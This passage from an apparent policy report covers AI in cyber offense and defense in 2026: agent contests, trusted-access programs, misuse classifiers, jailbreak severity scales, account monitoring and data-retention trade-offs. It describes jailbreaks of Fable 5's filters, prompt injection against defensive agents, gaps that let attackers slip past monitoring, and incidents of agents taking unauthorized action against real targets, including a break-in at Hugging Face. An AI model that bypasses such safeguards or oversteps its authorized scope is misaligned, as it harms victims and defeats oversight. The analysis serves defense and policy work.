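The gap between the defenders' 54.3% success rate and the attackers' 28.3% is statistically significant. These are shares of teams, not of vulnerabilities, so a defending team could count as successful after patching one flaw and leaving another open. When defenders also had to keep their services running, or had to both keep them running and keep every intruder out, their success rate no longer differed significantly from the attackers'.

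With only 46 teams, the difference between the attackers' 28.3% success rate and the defenders' 15.2% is compatible with anything from a small advantage for defenders to an advantage of about 30 percentage points for attackers, so it doesn't establish that attack and defense were equally hard. The comparison also depends heavily on how success is defined. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, so a defender who cared only about keeping intruders out would have succeeded 72% of the time. Many of these defenders failed the stricter tests because they had damaged their own systems. The agents often took services offline by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them.

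The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the framework that ran the agents, and they conclude that defenders urgently need to adopt such tools. They do report the stricter tests, whose results are less favorable to the product. The model is also old, and the 15-minute limit favors defenders because an attack takes several steps.

The same company later ran longer contests on larger networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on undefended networks, then added AI defenders. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when the network was undefended and none after a defender was added. In a business network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

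A smaller model, alias2-mini, can run on an organization's own computers. In tests, it was almost useless as an attacker but defended some simple networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. On the business network, which most resembled a real company's, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but then failed to replace the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending. This failure matters because poorly funded organizations are likely to want a cheap model like this.

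Most of the student teams still defended better than AI agents at a competition in April 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times article, describes that year's National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents against ten teams of eight students. The agents finished seventh out of 11. The two security veterans attacking them also used Claude, so the competition tested AI defenders against experts with AI. That is closer to the campaigns of autumn 2026 than a match between two unattended agents would be.

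### What happened when defenders went first

The best evidence from outside the lab comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving large American organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of them, including Anthropic itself, with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic does not serve. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

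Mosk found no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers. The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month, initially 1.4%, fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. Mosk calls this result only suggestive, partly because there were just 13 firms.

But the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of flaws exploited fell because total disclosures grew. That growth is good news, but it is weak evidence that defenders were finding flaws before attackers who would otherwise have used them. If defenders had been doing this on a large scale, the monthly number of exploited flaws should have fallen. Some benefits could take longer to appear, and the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

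Companies without access to Mythos may have gained too, because independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, turned to code where they didn't have to compete with it. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Their reports on the Glasswing firms' software may already have been declining, so Mythos may not explain the whole change.

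The study can't show whether customers installed the patches. It also covers mostly vulnerabilities published before ARTEX became widespread, so it provides little evidence of how the same firms fared in the autumn.

### Which defenders, and when?

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

| Source | Whose defense | Period | Who benefits more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holley | A browser maker with early access | Eventually | Defenders |
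| Rescorla | Software users in general | Now and for some time | Attackers |
| *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* | Organizations with old systems and little money | As AI spreads | Attackers |
| Mosk | 13 large American organizations | 2026 | Defenders found more flaws, but attackers exploited as many as before |
| Balassone and colleagues | One machine with an AI defender | 15 minutes | No clear winner under strict rules |

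Holley and Rescorla can both be right, because Holley is describing where software security may end up and Rescorla is describing the period before it gets there. The NCSC also thinks AI can ultimately be good for security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but its chief executive expects AI to first expose organizations that have neglected the basics.

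The sources disagree mainly about the long run. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* predicts that the attackers' advantage will persist, while *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that defensive AI could restore the balance. It also warns that defensive agents are themselves targets, since an attacker can plant text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Holley's argument seems stronger for a single, well-maintained program than for a whole organization, which also has employees to deceive, passwords to steal and settings that change often.

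In the short run, the evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage over organizations that patch slowly. It is mixed for organizations that can afford good models and people to act on the results. But a small company that keeps everything in well-run cloud services may be safer than a rich hospital full of equipment it can't update. Rescorla would put public money first into critical systems such as hospitals and power, and into widely used open-source software that no large company maintains. That seems sensible, because fixing shared software also helps organizations that couldn't have paid for the fix.

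### Should defenders build hacking agents?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders should develop advanced offensive agents themselves, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones attackers will combine or how an attack will unfold. An agent trained to attack could show this before a real attack. The paper proposes keeping such agents in isolated, closely audited practice networks and releasing stronger versions in stages. Developers would use what the agents learned to train other agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release just those to the public.

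The obvious objection is that the offensive agents will leak. The paper itself criticizes access controls on the grounds that even restricted models can leak, or that others can copy or rebuild them. It doesn't explain why its own agents would be safer, apart from recommending stricter isolation.

Isolation has also failed in practice. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a July 2026 hacking test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test did not follow the paper's rules. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face the same month is more troubling for the proposal, because OpenAI had believed its test environment was isolated.

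A supporter of the proposal could reply that AI systems would learn to hack even if nobody built these agents. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the skill came with better reasoning about code and greater independence. If attackers can download something similar a few months later, defenders lose those months of advantage when an agent leaks, which is a serious but limited harm. The reply gets weaker as a specialized agent's lead over other available systems grows, and that lead is also the reason to build the agent.

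Defenders can use agents to test their own systems without first settling whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The AI Security Institute's search of its own platform used existing models, and penetration testers already do similar work. Training a much stronger attacking agent is harder to justify until its developers can show that they can contain it. Researchers have often defended their offensive prototypes by saying they work too poorly to be dangerous, but this is no longer true of the best models.

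## Who should be allowed to use the strongest models for security work?

An AI company that blocks all hacking requests deprives defenders of one of their best tools, but allowing every request gives attackers the same tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each chosen trusted access, which means giving stronger or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

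### Applying for access

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organization applies once, through an administrator of the account it will use. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (who earn rewards for reporting flaws) can apply for themselves. An individual shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they plan to use Claude.

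The program has three tiers. The middle one is for red teams, which attack an organization with its permission to test its defenses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
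| Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Up to 25 | None |

For the Red Team tier, an established testing firm can show an accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together.

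Approved users still face limits. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. Members can normally use their access only on their own organization's systems and need separate permission to work for clients. Anthropic temporarily stores each organization's requests to check for misuse, unless the organization has an exemption. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

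OpenAI checks individuals in a similar way. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their account with a hardware security key, a small physical device used for logging in. Someone who turns this protection off can lose access and has to verify their identity again. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

### OpenAI's program

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, eight of them in finance. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to the American and British government institutes that test AI models. By June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: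 the ordinary model, a less restricted one for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attack testing.

In August, OpenAI introduced two new tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. They differ greatly because Blue removed only one of OpenAI's two layers of safeguards. It removed the separate software that screens requests but left the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. The test measured how often the models complied, not how often their exploits would have worked.

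The access each tier gives now also depends on the model. Under OpenAI's current rules, the Blue tier loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range. Loosening Astra's safeguards requires the Red tier, which individuals can't apply for. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, requires a further approval on top of Red.

An independent researcher therefore can't normally use OpenAI's strongest general model with fewer refusals. Anthropic lets individuals in its Defense tier use Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, but doesn't let them use it for penetration testing or exploit development. Anthropic's approach seems better for a lone researcher who mainly needs to confirm flaws, if its filters can reliably distinguish permitted tasks from prohibited ones.

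### Project Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and started by giving access to a small group it chose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the group on April 7. Eleven outside organizations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model.

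On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those admitted.

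Anthropic chose partners by how many people depend on them, not by how much help they need. A small town's water company would probably not have qualified, although it is much less able to protect itself than Apple. The choice still makes sense for a scarce and risky tool, because one fix in a widely used program can also protect many small organizations.

A week later, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable, the public form, has strong safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners. Misuse classifiers, which are small AI systems, check Fable's requests and answers for hacking tasks. When they block a request, Fable passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer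 harmful ones.

Anthropic still uses this arrangement, which lets it sell most of the model's abilities to everyone. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a science benchmark and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered performance very little, at least on that test. But the public product still contains the dangerous abilities, so an attacker who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos without applying for it.

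In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members to the Specialized tier. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most security work beyond ordinary secure coding.

### Google's program and withheld models

Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, announced in September, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave Argon first to a select group in this program. Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon on October 29. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Carbon also beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a general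 index.

Google's approach is stricter than the Fable arrangement while it lasts. A hospital that wanted to summarize medical research with Carbon couldn't use it at launch, even though Google restricted the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. But the restriction also prevented anyone outside the program from trying to get past the model's filters.

Withholding a model from the public is the strictest form of access control. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April and extended the practice to new frontier models in November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable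 models. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

The pause makes sense given how Fable works. If filters are the main thing stopping the public from using a model's hacking skills, a more capable model needs better filters to be equally safe. But withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent harm from the developer's own use of it, as when OpenAI's agents, running mostly on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face.

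Withholding a model also does not stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rival companies become more interested in copying it. This pressure may work on companies that compete for the same staff and customers. It is less likely to influence a developer abroad that publishes its models' weights, and one such developer may be enough for attackers.

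### What the checks can miss

A passport shows who someone is but not what they intend to do. The extortionist in the hospital example could work for a registered testing firm, and APT41's private hacking shows that a real employer is no guarantee either. Checks still help and should deter most novices, because a criminal who has shown a passport is easier to find and an accreditation takes effort to fake. An intelligence service has the money and patience to pass as a legitimate customer, but it also needs the access least.

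A very low rate of misuse matters more as a program grows. In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Suppose 200,000 organizations each have ten approved users, and one user in 10,000 is an attacker. The program would then have 200 attackers. At the same rate, Glasswing's 200 members, with ten users each, would have an average of 0.2 attackers, so probably none. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why good results from a small program don't guarantee that a large one will be safe.

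Thieves can also take over approved accounts. Stolen keys already give attackers access to models, and a key from an approved account would be worth more because it opens a model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic currently requires members of its Defense tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days. This limits how long a thief can use a key, but a thief may try it almost immediately, as hrbrmstr found. From December 15, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, which should make a stolen key much harder to use elsewhere.

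The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. It apologized, but didn't say in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

### Who is left out?

A penetration tester who works alone can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier as an individual, and a new firm may have to wait until it is a year old unless it has an accreditation or a credited discovery. A small clinic could apply for the Defense tier and expect an answer in two days, but it may have nobody with the time or skill to use the model. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens after the initial credits, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

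Foreign defenders face obstacles they can do little about. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Such caution is reasonable, but a hospital in an excluded country may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers.

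Foreign members can also lose access because of a US government decision. When the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A group of American organizations got Mythos 5 back first. A European defender that had built its security work around the model would have needed a substitute.

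AI companies make most of these decisions themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. OpenAI replies that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. Outsiders can't easily assess this because neither company's program pages give the number of applications, approvals or refusals.

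Developers mainly answer the complaint about exclusion by saying that people can benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can give the model instructions, and that the risk is much lower when a customer receives only a patch or a security alert. Anthropic therefore uses Mythos to scan the code of its large business customers and lets security companies build it into their products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf.

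This works well for a clinic that would have hired a security firm anyway, but it does little for independent researchers, whose work is directing the model themselves. It may also strengthen companies that are already large. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and belong to OpenAI's partner program, so a smaller competitor without access could struggle to match their products.

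OpenAI argues for giving more people access. It accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, but it expects attackers to get powerful models soon and wants defenders to have them first. This argument is stronger for tasks that open-weight models can already do, where refusing defenders does little to slow attackers, than for abilities that only a restricted model has.

### Does the head start help?

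Trusted access gives defenders a head start only if they get the model well before attackers get something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview by April 7, and the second group joined 56 days later. Anthropic opened applications for Mythos-class models to security teams in general on October 6, 182 days after the launch. If attackers had matched Mythos Preview after six months, October's applicants would have had almost no head start except on newer models, such as Mythos 5.1.

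The results so far are mixed. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws, but attackers exploited about as many as before. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see fixing flaws as the real bottleneck. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That count doesn't show how many of them attackers would have found, or whether customers installed the patches in time.

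Researchers could test this directly. They could take flaws that partners fixed with Mythos and give the old, unpatched code to open-weight models released some months later. Suppose those models find 300 out of 1,000 flaws, and most customers had already installed patches for 150 of the 300. The head start would then have closed 150 flaws before attackers could easily find them. Attackers exploited only 0.8% of the serious vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, and at that rate the head start would have prevented about one flaw from being exploited. The rate could be much higher once agents make exploits easier to develop, so researchers would need to measure it again.

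Anthropic could also learn from its waiting list. Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because demand is high. If Anthropic admitted eligible applicants in random order, it could compare those admitted early with those still waiting on how quickly they fixed flaws and how often attackers broke in. A few weeks may be too short to show a difference in break-ins, which are rare for any one organization, but it could be long enough to show one in patching.

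The companies should also publish how many approved accounts they have closed for being misused or stolen, and how many attacks involved approved accounts. If many did, the checks would need to be stricter. If the companies looked carefully and found hardly any, there would be a good case for admitting more small firms and independent researchers.

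## Can companies spot and stop misuse of their own models?

Trusted access programs check customers before they get a model, but not what they later do with it. To limit misuse after that point, a company that hosts a model trains it to refuse some requests, filters incoming requests, looks for suspicious patterns across each account, and has people investigate the worst cases. It can then close accounts and warn victims.

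### Refusals and filters

The first layer of defense is the model's own training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how its safety staff work with the people who train Claude so that it learns to recognize and decline requests for malicious code. The model still can't check whether a user has permission to test a network, and newer models aren't always stricter about claims of permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

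The second layer is the misuse classifier, which in Fable 5.1 works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, so it makes sense to run the larger model on only part of the traffic.

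Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, since blocked requests usually go to Opus 4.8. The filter therefore removes Fable 5.1's advantage over the weaker model, and an attacker still faces Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

After the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories that its filter tries to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
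|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of physical equipment | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow |

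Fable 5 therefore blocks legitimate penetration testers along with criminals, and the testers have to apply for trusted access.

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution and calls them a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who slips only slightly past the filter gets answers to requests that were probably harmless.

The margin gets in the way of defenders' work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO, a security news site, that Fable 5 had sent routine incident response and basic forensic work to the weaker model. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so those blocks were mistakes by its own standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. But that average covers all users, most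 of whom presumably do no security work, so security analysts probably triggered them far more often.

### Fable 5's revised classifier

People have bypassed the safeguards of many AI models, including Fable 5. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report led to the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

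Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and restored access on July 1. The company says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had been able to study, and the classifier could do much worse against an unreported one. Tests before the launch give some idea of how hard such techniques are to find. Participants in a program that paid outsiders for bypasses found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first test.

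Later changes made the filter less disruptive. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. Some of that drop may come from looser rules rather than better accuracy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form programmers write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Even with these changes, its filters trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

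### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The rating adds up scores for four things:

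- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise if, for example, no fix is likely soon.

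Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, it would have greatly increased an attacker's capability. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a model that found it today would score zero for capability gain.

On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would probably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. This is a reasonable way to measure uplift, but the rating depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. If several companies release models with similar weaknesses, each could point to the others and rate its own jailbreak as harmless. A developer also has an interest in a low rating, so an outside body such as the AI Security Institute would be a better judge.

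The discoverability score could also understate the risk from a jailbreak that an intelligence service found and kept secret. The jailbreak would score low because few people could obtain it, even though the service might be the most dangerous user. Reviewers could raise the rating if they knew the service had it.

### From one request to a whole account

A filter may miss an attack if each step looks harmless on its own. To catch such attacks, Anthropic has a model summarize each interaction, then analyzes an account's summaries together for signs of misuse. It also compares activity with normal use, since a sudden spike may mean that someone has stolen a key.

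This shows a user's purpose much better than a single request does, but it has gaps. The provider sees what the user asks for and what the agent's tools send back to the model, but may not see what an attacker does elsewhere with the answer. Resellers' accounts mix requests from many customers, and an attacker can divide the work among several providers. The criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls used several commercial AI services, so each provider may have seen only part of the operation.

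Human investigators can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's staff compare suspicious activity with outside reports and follow social media, messaging services and hacker forums. They can find patterns that the automated systems weren't built to detect, but they can examine only a tiny fraction of the traffic.

When a company confirms misuse, it can warn the user or close the account. Anthropic also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, because a banned user may come back under another name. A ban doesn't stop the user from switching to a competitor's model or to one that nobody monitors.

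Warnings can help people whom a ban doesn't protect. An attacker's requests may name the organizations under attack, so the AI company can alert them even if they aren't its customers. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. In June 2026 it promised to tell the US government about significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Other AI companies need such information too, preferably early enough to look for the same attacker among their own customers.

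### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are probably a very small share of an AI company's users, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 10 million accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
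| Attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only about one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to an attacker, so a company that closed them all would cut off about 100 innocent customers for each attacker. Having a person check each account for half an hour would take about 5,000 hours, more than two years of work for one full-time employee.

A second automated check could make the work manageable. Suppose it keeps 95% of the flagged attackers and clears 99% of the innocent accounts. That leaves about 94 attackers and 100 innocent accounts, which a person could review in under 100 hours, but the second check would miss five more attackers. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag penetration testers as criminals, the second will clear far fewer innocent accounts.

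The result depends heavily on how common attackers are. If 10,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to attackers, the original detector would be right about half the time when it flagged an account.

Companies can block requests much more freely than they can ban accounts, because a mistaken block does less harm. A programmer whose harmless request triggers Fable's filter still gets an answer from a weaker model, while a mistaken ban could stop a whole company's work.

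### Thirty days of customer data

Many business customers use zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Automated systems can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't go back and compare it with earlier ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI's Houze on requests that each look like ordinary research but together may reveal an attempted cyberattack.

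For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage and data extortion as campaigns that Anthropic's classifiers can detect only across many requests. The company says it doesn't use the data for training and normally deletes it after 30 days. Thirty days is long enough to catch a fast campaign but covers only a small part of a year-long espionage operation.

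Google uses a narrower rule for its less advanced models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says Google may log a customer's prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. The narrower rule protects more customers' privacy, but investigators may not have earlier requests that seemed harmless at the time.

Many of Anthropic's business customers found its rule hard to accept. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have to control who sees confidential material, and adding a company that stores it can mean changing contracts and notifying their own customers. On September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

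Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to provide staff to handle these alerts.

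The new system wasn't generally available by early December. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. For these customers, it has temporarily given up monitoring it considers necessary to detect the most sophisticated misuse. The risk is probably small if the customers are well-known banks, but someone who stole one of their keys would be harder to spot.

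Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it also looks for patterns across requests while the content stays in customer-controlled storage. The main difference is that OpenAI receives a limited alert with the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts only to the customer.

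### Who can read a flagged conversation?

Help Net Security reports that nobody at Anthropic reads what its new system flags, and OpenAI made a similar promise about its staff in an August announcement. The companies' documentation shows that whether staff read flagged material depends on the customer's arrangement with the company.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read it if the system flags it |
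|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on some platforms | A small group of approved reviewers, whose access Anthropic logs |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage and fully automated review | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer's staff, unless the customer shares it with OpenAI |
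| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No human reviewer at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's reviewers |

Customers of Anthropic's system have to choose this protection. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could store its own data and still allow Anthropic's staff to review flagged conversations. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged content for up to two years even under zero data retention. It doesn't make clear whether this applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so a cautious customer should ask before signing.

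OpenAI's exception is clearer. Its staff normally can't read flagged content under Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI says it can move a specific customer to Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing first, and can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review.

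Each company's approach suits a different kind of attacker. If a thief is using a bank's key, the bank can best judge an alert because it knows what work its employees are doing. If the customer is the attacker, perhaps through a front company, an alert sent only to the customer is useless and may warn the attacker. OpenAI's limited alert is better in that case. But OpenAI may have to decide whether to cut off a customer knowing only the alert's type and severity, and the base-rate example shows how often such an alert could be wrong.

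These arrangements don't cover most individual users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, and The Next Web notes that OpenAI's system leaves consumer ChatGPT plans unchanged. A criminal with an ordinary subscription therefore gets no extra privacy from either system. The dispute matters most for misuse involving stolen business accounts, dishonest employees and companies that hide an attacker.

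### When a ban comes too late

A company often discovers an attacker only after the first break-in. The extortionist Anthropic exposed in August 2025 may already have affected 17 organizations, and Check Point Research found criminals who had relied on Claude Code for weeks. In the espionage case, Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. Some attackers in 2026 needed less than three hours to gain privileged access to a victim's systems. An investigation that takes days can't stop a break-in that fast, so preventing it depends on the model's refusals and the filter.

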